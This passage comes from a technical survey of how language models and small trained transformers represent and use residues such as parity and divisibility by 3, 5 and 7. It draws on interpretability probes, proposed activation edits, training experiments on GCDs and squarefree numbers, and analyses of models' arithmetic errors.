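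They also tried to repair mistakes. They found calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, copying activations for about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying activations for random neurons corrected almost none.

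Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has one set of arithmetic neurons and fails in some forms because those neurons have the wrong activations. But the successful run used the same numbers, so it had the same answer, and the copied activations came from the later layers, where the answer emerges. The repair may have worked by copying over an answer that the model had already computed in the successful run. The result still shows that these neurons affect the output in the same way in each form, but not that they reach the answer in the same way.

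The neurons' roles were only partly stable. Naganna and colleagues sorted them into broad families, such as "residue of the result" or "range of one of the numbers", and a neuron could belong to several. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared addition neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three forms, compared with between 20% and 25% for the other operations. Partial overlap was higher, and well above chance. The families don't distinguish between moduli, so a neuron that matched parity in symbols and the residue modulo 5 in words would count as unchanged.

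Residue neurons were common in all three forms, but nearly all responded to the result. The counts below are for the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B.

| What the neuron responds to | Symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue of the result | 596 | 606 | 558 |
| Residues of both numbers | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Residue of one number | 17 | 11 | 19 |

### Why sums don't settle the matter for verdicts

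In all of these experiments, the model has to produce the result of a calculation, or a month, day or hour that depends on one. None of them changes a residue while the model decides whether a number is even, divisible by 3 or prime.

Models may handle parity questions somewhat differently from addition. To judge whether 323 is even, a model needs the residue of a number in the question rather than of a sum. Very few of the neurons in the table above respond to that, so the information is probably elsewhere. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3 8B's first layer that is active for numbers ending in 8, before the model has combined the two numbers.

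Models also use partly different neurons for different operations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction shared only 19% of the top 100 units-digit neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. Since addition and subtraction are such similar tasks, the neurons for answering "Is it even?" may differ more from those for either operation.

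A model could do well even on the division problems in these studies without being able to recognise multiples of the divisor, because the problems ask only for the whole-number part of the answer. The correct response to "45 ÷ 4 =", for example, is 11, which leaves out the remainder of 1 that shows 45 isn't a multiple of 4.

How likely a model is to use a residue in its judgment probably depends on the modulus. Llama 3 models represent parity clearly and use it in addition, so it would be surprising if they ignored it when asked whether a number is even. It is less clear whether they would use the residue modulo 3. Probes can read it almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, but 3 isn't among the periods that Feucht and colleagues recovered from sums in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

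### An experiment on "even", "divisible" and "prime"

A direct test would change one residue in a model's representation of a number while the model answers a yes/no question about that number, without changing the digits in the text or the represented approximate size. Llama-3-8B is suitable because each three-digit number is a single token, and probes can recover the number's residues modulo 2, 3 and 5 from that token's representation.

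Researchers would find a cosine and a sine direction for each period T. These would be at right angles to each other, to the direction for size and to the directions for other periods. Feucht and colleagues found that the directions for different periods were already almost at right angles in layer 18. To change a number's residue from a to b, researchers would rotate its hidden state by 360° × (b − a)/T in the plane of the cosine and sine directions, around the average for all numbers. For T = 2, they would reverse the number's position along the only direction. A residue modulo 5 needs a second rotation by twice the angle, because a feature that goes around twice in five steps also repeats every five integers.

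The prime 331 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2, 3 or 5. If the model relies on the residues, the edits should have these effects.

| Edit to 331 | "Even?" | "Divisible by 3?" | "Divisible by 5?" | "Prime?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residue modulo 2: 1 to 0 | becomes yes | no change | no change | less likely |
| Residue modulo 3: 1 to 0 | no change | becomes yes | no change | less likely |
| Residue modulo 3: 1 to 2 | no change | no change | no change | no change |
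| Residue modulo 5: 1 to 0 | no change | no change | becomes yes | less likely |
| Residue modulo 5: 1 to 2 | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Random direction, same distance | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Edits in random directions test whether any disturbance of that size changes the answer. Edits that change the residue from 1 to 2 are a stricter control, because they move the hidden state in the same plane and by the same distance as the edits from 1 to 0 but do not change the correct answer. An effect that appears only when the new residue is zero would be hard to explain as general damage.

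The researchers should measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no", not just record the answer, since an edit may weaken a confident "no" without overturning it. They should also ask the model whether the number is odd, because an edit that makes it say "yes" to everything would raise the probability of "yes" both when asked whether 331 is even and when asked whether it is odd.

The layer at which an edit is made also matters. In the addition circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, attention copies the two numbers to the final token in layers 15 and 16. If the model handles yes/no questions similarly, an edit at the number's own token must come before those layers, or the final token will already have the original residue.

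Parity is the hardest residue to isolate, because the period-10 circle also contains it. If only the period-2 feature were edited, the model's state for 331 would indicate an even number that ends in 1. A second version of the experiment could also turn the period-10 features by half a circle, which changes the last digit from 1 to 6 without changing the residue modulo 5. If "even" became more likely only in the second version, the model's parity judgment would depend on the last digit rather than on a separate parity feature. The residue modulo 3 is easier to isolate because none of the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 or 100 contains it.

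For primality, the size of the effect would help show what information the model uses. Of the 900 three-digit numbers, 240 have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, and 143 of those are prime. A well-calibrated model that used only the residues modulo 2, 3 and 5 would give 331 a 60% chance of being prime, falling to zero after any edit that makes a residue zero. If it used only the last digit, the probability would be 40% before any edit, and edits modulo 3 wouldn't change it. A model that had memorised 331 as a prime might stay close to 100% whatever the edit.

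The reverse edit helps to show whether a model relies on residues or on memorized answers. The number 327 is 3 × 109, so it has no factor of 2 or 5. Changing its residue modulo 3 from 0 to 1 should raise the probability of "prime" from zero to about 60% in a model that relies on the three residues, but should have little effect in one that has memorized that 327 is composite. Testing all 240 numbers without small factors, and a similar number of multiples of 3, would average out the effects of memorized facts about particular numbers.

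If editing the parity feature didn't change the model's answer to "Is 331 even?", the researchers would still need to show that the edit had worked. They could make the same edit while the model completes "331 + 0 =", which should make even numbers more likely. If it did, the model would probably be getting parity for the first question from something other than that feature. For the residue modulo 3, an unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because addition doesn't need that residue and so can't confirm that the edit worked.

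The edits should start at normal strength (α = 1) and increase from there. If the verdict about 331 changed at α = 1, the model would be relying on the feature in an internal state close to those that actual input numbers produce. If it changed only at α = 10, later layers could respond to the feature, but the model might still answer the question another way without the edit.

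## Training experiments: what small models learn from residues and digits

It is hard to tell how a large language model uses residues, partly because nobody controls what it learned from. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on one task, with inputs and answers they choose. For some of these networks, residues were the best available evidence, so researchers can compare the networks' guesses with the best guesses that the residues allow.

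### Greatest common divisors

Charton (2024), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. The models received numbers up to a million as digits in a chosen base.

In base 10, a model gave the correct GCD for 84.7% of random pairs but could produce only 13 of the GCDs up to 100: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. None of these has a prime factor other than 2 or 5. The score was high because small GCDs are common. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, and about 84% have one of the 13 values.

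When the true GCD was not on its list, the model answered with the largest number on the list that divides the true GCD. For example, it answered 5 for pairs with a GCD of 15 and 1 for pairs with a GCD of 7. This is the best guess for a reasoner who can test only for factors of 2 and 5. If two numbers share neither factor, their GCD is 1 in 84% of cases.

The base determined which divisors the models learned first.

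| Base | Random pairs right | GCDs up to 100 learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

In base 30 the final digit shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides a number, while in base 31 it shows only whether 31 does. Model size hardly mattered. In base 30, a model with 300,000 parameters got 93.3% of pairs right and one with 714 million got 93.4%.

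Models learned other divisors later and suddenly. One base-1000 model had learned 13 products of 2s and 5s by epoch 84 (an epoch was 300,000 examples) and then made no visible progress for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs. Almost every number up to a million has at most two digits in base 1000, and the sum of those digits has the same residue modulo 3 as the number. The model therefore had to learn the residues of a thousand different digits but combine only two for each number.

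Charton also changed the mix of training numbers so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones. The base-10 model then learned 48 GCDs instead of 13. It learned 2, 4 and 5 by epoch 3, 3 by epoch 25, 7 by epoch 220 and 11 by epoch 750. So base 10 makes 3 and 7 slower to learn, but a small transformer can still learn them.

In a further experiment, every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common in training. The base-10 model still grouped pairs by their shared factors of 2 and 5, but its answer for each group changed from one epoch to the next because no GCD within a group was more common than the others. For pairs sharing neither factor, it answered 1 at epoch 266, mostly 11 or 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%, although it was still distinguishing the same groups.

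### Guessing whether a number is squarefree

A number is *squarefree* if no square above 1 divides it. The *Möbius function* is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree. For squarefree numbers, it is +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 if they have an odd number. The function is −1 for the prime 4,327, +1 for 4,321 = 29 × 149, and 0 for 4,324, which is a multiple of 4.

In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) used Charton's code to train transformers with about ten million parameters on these two functions. The inputs were the residues of numbers up to 10¹³ modulo each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. Lowry-Duda chose these inputs because residues modulo 2, 3 and 5 don't directly show whether 4, 9 or 25 divides a number. A network that sees digits can learn to recognise multiples of 4, 9 and 25. Classifying those multiples as not squarefree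 and all other numbers as squarefree is right about 97% of the time.

| Task | Always giving the commonest answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Squarefree or not | 60.79% | 70.64% |
| Möbius function | 39.2% | 50.98% |

Lowry-Duda found no sign that a model was reconstructing the number from its 100 residues and looking for square factors, although the residues determine any number in this range exactly. Similar models failed to learn from the residues whether a number was above or below 5 × 10¹², and did poorly at finding its remainder on division by 4. A model that received only the residues modulo 2 and 3 still reached 70.1% on the squarefree task.

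#### Why parity helps

Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number. There are therefore as many even squarefree numbers up to X as odd ones up to X/2, which is half as many as there are odd ones up to X. So one third of squarefree numbers are even. The share of all numbers that are squarefree is 6/π², or about 0.608, which gives

P(squarefree, given even) = (1/3 × 0.608) / (1/2) = 0.405

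P(squarefree, given odd) = (2/3 × 0.608) / (1/2) = 0.811.

Answering "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even one is correct for 81.1% of odd numbers and 59.5% of even ones, or 70.3% overall. This rule accounts for almost all of the trained model's advantage.

The residue modulo 3 changes the probabilities but not the best guess.

| Number | Share of all numbers | Probability of being squarefree |
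|---|---|---|
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 0.912 |
| Odd multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 0.608 |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 0.456 |
| Multiple of 6 | 1/6 | 0.304 |

Adding residues modulo odd primes never makes "squarefree" the better guess for an even number, because half of all even numbers are multiples of 4. For odd numbers, the guess changes only in rare cases, such as most odd multiples of 105 = 3 × 5 × 7. Lowry-Duda calculates that using the first 25 primes would raise accuracy only to 70.34%. The trained model's 70.64% is slightly higher, but the breakdown of its results covers 20,000 numbers, and accuracy on a sample of that size normally varies by about 0.3 points by chance. We therefore cannot tell from the accuracy whether the model used many residues or little more than parity.

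On squarefree numbers, the model did no better than guessing whether the Möbius function was +1 or −1. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) supports this result with proofs of limits on several kinds of machine learning, and argues that a network may learn to detect squarefree numbers but not the sign. The function is −1 for every prime and +1 for every product of two different primes, so a model that could recover the sign could rule out such products, including those like 4,321 that a few small residues fail to separate from primes.

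### Supplying periodic features

Finding a residue becomes almost trivial if a network receives features with the right period. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this on numbers up to about 4.3 billion in *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*. A simple network did no better than chance on parity when it received each number as a single value, but reached 86% accuracy when it received the decimal digits as separate inputs. BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, got parity right every time from the digits but did no better than chance modulo 3. With the digit sum added to its input, it was right every time modulo 3 as well.

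They then replaced the network with linear regression on sines and cosines. For the modulus 3 it learned, with rounded coefficients,

1 − 0.577 sin(2πn/3) − cos(2πn/3),

which equals 0, 1 and 2 for n = 0, 1 and 2 and then repeats. The regression used 150 training numbers and classified all 50 test numbers correctly, both for this modulus and for 7.

But Wu and colleagues chose the periods themselves. For modulus 7, they supplied three pairs of waves. Together with the constant, these give the formula seven adjustable coefficients, as many as there are residue classes. The formula can therefore fit any assignment of values to the classes, including 1 for multiples of 7 and 0 for everything else. The experiment shows that a later layer could easily use a period-7 feature, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

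*IntSeqBERT* (Nakasho, 2026) gave a model periodic features for every modulus from 2 to 101. The model was trained on 274,705 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences to predict hidden terms from the visible ones, so it never received the hidden terms' residues. If the visible terms are 3, 6, 9 and 15, for example, their residues modulo 3 are all 0, which suggests that the hidden term is also a multiple of 3.

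The table compares the largest version with one that received only the sizes and signs of the terms, and with one that had a separate token for each number up to 19,999.

| Residue predicted | With periodic features | Size and sign only | Separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2 | 85.65% | 72.13% | 81.40% |
| Modulo 3 | 72.62% | 53.72% | 65.22% |
| Modulo 5 | 60.37% | 42.63% | 50.07% |
| Modulo 10 | 58.38% | 39.47% | 49.25% |

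Removing the periodic features lowers accuracy by 13.5 points for parity and by 18 to 19 points for 3, 5 and 10, contrary to Nakasho's claim that parity is the most sensitive modulus. The model with separate tokens did fairly well even though it had to learn every residue from the sequences and used one "unknown" token for all negative numbers and all numbers from 20,000 upwards. Each model had only one training run, and closely related sequences may have appeared in both training and test data, so small differences mean little.

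### The prime-indicator test

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) tested a model on primes without showing it the numbers' digits. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters entirely on synthetic sequences, each from a different randomly generated process. They then froze its weights and had it predict a string with one symbol for each whole number, 1 if the number is prime and 0 if not. The model predicted each symbol from the earlier symbols in the string.

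The score is the logarithmic penalty from the earlier calculations, in bits. After a million symbols, the model's average penalty was 0.28 bits per symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only the density of primes, 1/ln n. Both figures are for numbers near a million, not averages over the whole string, so they are directly comparable with the penalties for predictors that also use residues. Those penalties are 0.298 bits with parity alone, 0.273 with the residues modulo 2 and 5, and 0.252 with the residues modulo 2 and 3.

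The model's loss lies between what parity alone would give and what divisibility by 2 and 5 together would give. The simple local rule that two neighbouring numbers are never both prime (apart from 2 and 3) can't explain this, because it reduces the loss only to about 0.367. The model has evidently learned much of the regularity that small divisors create, and slightly more than parity accounts for.

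But a loss close to 0.273 bits doesn't show that the model learned to use divisibility by 2 and 5. Its loss would also be about 0.28 bits if it gave every even number almost no chance of being prime, odd multiples of 3 a 10% chance and all other odd numbers a 16.5% chance. It would then be using divisibility by 3 only weakly and divisibility by 5 not at all, so the average loss can't distinguish between these explanations.

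Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich could distinguish them by comparing the model's probabilities at different positions. If the model had learned only parity, it should give every odd number near a million about a 14.5% chance of being prime. If it had also learned the residue modulo 3, the chance should be zero for odd multiples of 3 and about 22% for other odd numbers.

Even a clear result would concern residues in the spacing of symbols rather than in last digits, because the model never receives a written number such as "4323". It can only detect that, after the first few symbols, the ones always fall an even number of places apart. Its training may have prepared it for this, because parts of the synthetic processes update at intervals that are always powers of two (2, 4, 8 or more steps). An advantage for parity in this model could therefore come from those intervals, whereas in a model trained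 on text it could come from base 10.

### Predicting factorization patterns

Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, gave a model more information about each number by replacing it with a code for the shape of its prime factorization, drawn as a tree. Every prime becomes 10, every product of two different primes becomes 1010, and every product of three different primes becomes 101010. The codes don't show which primes are involved, so 6, 10, 14 and 15 all have the code 1010. They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on the codes for the numbers up to 10¹¹ and had it continue stretches of the sequence it hadn't seen.

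About 30% of the numbers the model predicted to be prime were prime, and it identified about 30% of the primes. In the test ranges, 3 to 4% of all numbers are prime, as are at most about 17% of those not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so the model had evidence beyond the residues modulo those four primes. Some of it may have come from the tokenizer, which can join the end of one code to the start of the next, so where a token ends can be evidence of what follows.

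The model often predicted a product of two different primes where the true number was prime. This resembles Lowry-Duda's result, in which the network could partly detect squarefree numbers but not count their prime factors, but there are simpler explanations. Breccia and colleagues note that the codes for squarefree numbers resemble one another, since all are repetitions of 10. Also, 61% of numbers are squarefree, so many wrong predictions would be squarefree by chance.

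A separate test provides better evidence that the model learned something about divisibility. One of any four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 4, so four squarefree numbers can never occur in a row. The model gave much lower probabilities to sequences ending in more than three squarefree numbers than to those ending in three or fewer. It could have learned this from a pattern that repeats every four places, without representing why the pattern holds. The researchers claim only that the rule leaves a statistical trace in the model's probabilities.

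### What carries over to models trained on text

The effect of notation is the finding most likely to carry over. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on numbers up to two million written in English words. They varied how often different numbers appeared, following a wave with a period of 10 or 3. The model learned the period-10 pattern almost perfectly, reducing a measure of its mismatch with the true frequencies by 98%. With period 3, the mismatch grew by 6%. The last word of "one hundred and twelve" shows the number's position in a cycle of ten, but finding its position in a cycle of three requires combining several words.

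The experiments by Fu and colleagues with base 15 and different tokenizers support the same conclusion, as does the order in which Charton's base-10 model learned divisors: 2 and 5 first, then 3, and much later 7. Probes on Llama-3-8B find residues modulo 2, 3 and 5, but not 7. This similarity doesn't show that Llama learned the residues in that order or by the same route. But Charton's model did eventually learn 7, which makes it less likely that Llama's weakness at 7 comes from a general inability of transformers to learn that residue.

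The size results are less likely to carry over to language models. Charton's models trained on hundreds of millions of examples of one task, so even a tiny network could learn the easy divisors. A language model has to learn divisibility from scattered mentions in its training text, and a larger model may learn more from a few examples.

These experiments also don't show that a language model gives residues the right weight. The small networks learned from large, correctly labeled samples with known proportions of each answer, and their guesses adapted to those proportions. Numbers whose primality people discuss in text are probably prime, or prime-looking, far more often than numbers chosen at random. A model that learned from such text would tend to overestimate the chance that a random number is prime, even if it identified the residues correctly.

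## Error studies: parity, last digits and remainders

A model's wrong answers can be evidence of which residues it had available. The product 47 × 68 is 3,196, and a model that answers 3,176 is off by 20, so its answer still has the correct residues modulo 2, 4, 5 and 10. If a model tracks a residue separately from the exact value, its wrong answers should have the correct residue more often than chance would predict.

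### What chance allows

Every digit shares its parity with four of the other nine. A model that replaced correct digits with random wrong ones would therefore keep their parity 44.4% of the time, but errors in arithmetic often aren't random.

In sums, wrong digits are often off by one, which always changes the digit's parity. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Shape of Addition*, using 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers by Qwen3-4B. They propose that the model estimates, with slight noise, how much the columns to the right contribute to each column. If that contribution is 0.98, the correct carry is 0, but a small error can push the estimate past 1, and the model then writes a digit that is one too high.

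Errors of this kind can't affect the last digit, because it has no columns to its right. A sum can therefore be wrong in the middle and still have the right residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Gemma 2 2B got 3,329 of 319,972 additions wrong. All but one of the wrong sums had the wrong hundreds digit, but 84% had the right last digit, compared with the 10% expected if the last digit were random. Gemma writes one digit per token, so it produces the last digit in a separate forward pass and can get it right after getting the sum's size wrong.

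Other addition errors may change the last digit. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models often shifted one number relative to the other, as if adding 5,555,550 instead of 555,555 to 123,456. If a model kept that shift through to the last digit, its answer would end in 6, the last digit of 123,456, instead of 1.

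A model can also get parity right because it habitually writes even or odd numbers. According to *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 2.5-32B tended to answer 12 when it counted lists of 11 common words and 14 when it counted lists of 15. If most of the correct answers in a test were even, this habit would look like good tracking of parity. Other tasks bring out a preference for odd numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that 27 of 33 instruction-tuned models prefer odd numbers when choosing a number up to 100. This preference remains after allowing for the models' avoidance of round numbers, which by itself favors odd choices. A fair baseline therefore has to account for the digits a model tends to write.

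### Parity in wrong products

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked for a parity effect in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. These included every pair of one- or two-digit numbers and random samples of the larger pairs. The prompt contained only the calculation, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps.

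| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The baseline for parity is between 44% and 46% for every model. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and they were 12.7 times as likely to be off by an even amount as by an odd one. For example, 47 × 68 is 3,196, and errors like 3,176, where the tens digit is off by two, were far more common than errors like 3,186, where it is off by one.

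Most of the tens-digit errors (2,920) came from products of numbers with at most two digits. The model got about 3,000 of those products wrong, so nearly every wrong answer had a wrong tens digit. This is probably because the tens digit is hard to guess. A rough estimate of the product gives its leading digit, and the last digits of the factors give its last digit, but neither gives the tens digit. In products of two three-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is similarly hard to guess. Qwen3.5-2B got it wrong 1,670 times, and the wrong digit had the correct parity in 91% of those cases.

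#### Digit parity and number parity

A product's parity depends only on its last digit, but its residue modulo 4 also depends on the parity of its tens digit. Changing the tens digit by an even amount changes the number by a multiple of 20, which leaves the residue modulo 4 unchanged, while changing it by an odd amount shifts the residue by 2. So if a model's answer has the right last digit and a tens digit of the right parity, it also has the right residue modulo 4.

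Some of these cases are easy because the product of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4, and a multiple of 4 has an odd tens digit if it ends in 2 or 6 and an even one otherwise. But only about a quarter of the problems have two even factors. If the errors were spread evenly across problems and the model always kept parity in that quarter but guessed elsewhere, the overall rate would be about 58%. The 92.7% must therefore include many cases where this shortcut doesn't apply.

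The evidence about the parity of the product itself comes from the units column and is much weaker. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong units digits had the right parity 89.8% of the time, against a baseline of 79.1%. The baseline is high because about three quarters of all products are even, since a product is odd only if both factors are odd, and the model also tends to write even units digits. To calculate it, Bolton and colleagues took the model's own distribution of digits in each column, removed the correct digit for each error and measured the share of the remaining probability on digits of the right parity.

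Among the products with a wrong units digit, the correct digit was even in 84.7% of cases. A model that made its errors on the same products and always wrote an even digit would keep parity 84.7% of the time, only 5 points less than Qwen3.5-2B. The tens column doesn't have this problem, because only 49.5% of the correct digits there were even.

#### Carries, accuracy and tokenization

The pattern reverses in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, so most had the wrong parity. This would happen if the model estimated the leading digits from the product's approximate size, since a small error can turn 39,900 into 40,100. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were on average only 1.1% away from the correct product.

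Carrying errors explain the multiplication results less well than the addition results. Bolton and colleagues fitted Wen and colleagues' model to the two-digit products, and it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line did. One reason may be that carries are much larger in multiplication. When three numbers are added, the columns to the right contribute less than 3 to any column, but in 99 × 99 they can contribute about 17.

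It is not clear why only the Qwen models show the parity effect. Tokenization does not seem to explain it, because Gemma has one token per digit, as Qwen does, and shows no effect. Llama groups up to three digits into a token, but putting spaces between the digits, so that Llama had to process them separately, made no difference. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate to show the effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit products right and still kept the parity of most wrong hundreds digits. Keeping parity also doesn't go with better arithmetic, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right but had a weaker effect.

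Bolton and colleagues think that Qwen represents parity more robustly than the exact digit, perhaps with periodic features. They have not yet tested this inside the model, but they propose training probes to see whether the residue modulo 2 stays readable where the residue modulo 10 becomes harder to read, and intervening on pairs of problems that differ in parity. A feature with period 20 would also fit the errors in the tens column, because a model with that feature and a rough estimate of the product's size would tend to be off by multiples of 20. Feucht and colleagues recovered such a feature from Llama-3.1-8B's additions, but the smaller Llama in this experiment kept parity no more often than chance, so if it has the same feature, it doesn't use it effectively in multiplication.

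### First digits right and last digits wrong

An earlier study, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024), found models failing at the easiest digit of a product. It tested Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, 2023 models that read and write numbers one digit at a time. The researchers ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured the probability it gave to the correct digit. The table shows averages over ten problems of each size.

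| Model | Size of factors | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, given all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 × 2 digits | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 × 5 digits | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 × 2 digits | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 × 5 digits | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 × 2 digits | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 × 5 digits | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

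One example is 592 × 392 = 232,064. A model only has to multiply 2 by 2 to get the last digit. Both Llama models gave the first digit, 2, with high confidence but wrote the final 4 in only about 20% of samples.

Gambardella and colleagues call the first digit the hard one because, in rare cases, it depends on every digit of both factors. But they also point out that a model could round the factors to 600 and 400 and get 240,000, which has the right first digit. This makes their result less surprising for the first digit than for the last.

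Models may get the last digit wrong partly because they write the wrong number of digits. For 592 × 392, the models' most common output in the sixth position was a marker that ends the answer. A model that left out a middle digit could have written the correct final 4 in fifth place and still counted as wrong. Supplying the earlier digits prevents this, which may be why the probability of the last digit rises even though its value doesn't depend on them. But in the five-digit problems that probability reached only 0.55 at best, so writing the wrong number of digits is unlikely to be the only problem.

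These results suggest that models don't always use last-digit residues when they have them. Levy and Geva's probes could read all the digits of a number from Mistral 7B about 92% of the time, so the last digits of the factors were almost certainly available to the model, but it still had to combine them. Barman and colleagues found a similar gap in a small Llama model, where a probe could read the last digits of two numbers but not the last digit of their sum.

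Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Faith and Fate* that models learned to predict a product's first digit, its number of trailing zeros, and its last digit, which they got from the last digits of the factors. Their experiments included fine-tuning GPT-3 on multiplication, and thousands of worked products may teach the last-digit rule more reliably than ordinary text does. If so, whether a model uses a last-digit residue would depend on what it has been trained to do, and a model that uses the last digit to call 4,323 odd might not use last digits to multiply.

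### An impossible remainder

In an informal test on LessWrong, *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, GPT-4.1 gave 53% probability to 59 and 46% to 58 when asked for 1025 modulo 57. The correct answer is 56, since 57 × 17 = 969 and 1025 − 969 = 56. A remainder after division by 57 can't be more than 56, so the model put 99% of its probability on impossible answers, which fails the coherence test for a reasonable guess.

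The prompts covered every number from 970 to 1025 and included an instruction to reply with only the number. The correct remainders run from 1 to 56, and GPT-4.1's top answer was usually right or off by at most 3. It was more accurate at the lower end of the range. For 1018, where the remainder is 49, it gave 60% to 52 and 40% to 53.

In both examples, subtracting 966 instead of 969 gives the preferred answer. The results fit an approximate estimate that drifts upwards better than a misremembered product. If the model had misremembered 57 × 17 as 966, it would have been off by 3 throughout the range, including at the lower end, where it did well. The estimate apparently outweighed both the last digit of 1025 − 969, which is 6, and the rule that a remainder must be smaller than the modulus.

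A commenter on the post found a different kind of impossible answer. Given "15 mod 7 =", Gemma 2 2B's most likely answer was 8, followed by the correct answer, 1. The answer 8 is in the right residue class, because it also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. The model may have subtracted 7 once and stopped too early. GPT-4.1's 59 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 57, so it is in the wrong class as well as out of range. These few examples from two models don't show how common either mistake is.

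### Direct tests of parity and divisibility

Nobody seems to have published a simple test of how the length of a number affects models' immediate answers about whether it is even or divisible by 3 or 7. The nearest parity test is in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), where models label each number in a list, such as 18010 or 89449, as odd or even. The prompt states the last-digit rule. But the study tests the effect of longer lists, not longer numbers, and a wrong label may come from losing track of the position in the list rather than from misjudging parity.

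*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a task that resembles the digit-sum rule for divisibility by 3. The letters a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and a string is valid if its letters add up to a multiple of 3. Language models did worse on this task than on the average task in the study. But they had to discover the rule from examples, and none of 1,000 written solutions mentioned a sum or a modulus. The models may have failed because they didn't think of adding rather than because they couldn't add modulo 3.

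There is little evidence on the modulus 7 beyond the LessWrong commenter's report that GPT-5.5 can't reliably spot multiples of 7 in a countdown. Wu and colleagues asked several language models how to check divisibility by each prime up to 31, but this doesn't test whether a model can apply the rules it states.

Word problems provide some evidence about exact division, although the models wrote out their working. In one example from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 550 cups of dog food by 110 cups per bag to get 5 bags. It then rounded up to 6 as if there were a remainder, reasoning that the buyer couldn't purchase a fraction of a bag.

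In a follow-up with quotients from 3 to 300, the model made this mistake more often when the quotient had fewer divisors. The study describes such quotients as closer to prime, but they are also more likely to be odd. All the primes in this range are odd, while most numbers with three pairs of non-trivial divisors, such as 24, 30 and 42, are even. The model may therefore have been reacting to parity or the last digit. Comparing odd quotients with different numbers of divisors, such as 101 and 105, would help separate these explanations.

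A direct test would need equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, because always answering "no" is right 67% of the time for divisibility by 3 and 86% for divisibility by 7. Fu and colleagues' probes recovered parity almost perfectly from seven models for numbers up to 999,999, so those models' parity answers should stay accurate from three digits to six. The probing results also suggest that their answers about divisibility by 7 should be close to guessing at both lengths. For divisibility by 3, a sharp drop in Llama-3-8B's accuracy between those lengths would suggest that the model represents the residues of individual tokens but can't add them.

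### People and the number 798

People also make parity mistakes. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, even though they know that only the last digit matters. They did so both with and without a time limit, so haste can't fully explain the mistake. A sizeable minority thought that 400 was more even than 798. Barncard (2013), in *Even or odd*, a university news article about the research, points out that 798 is "mostly odd", since two of its three digits are odd.

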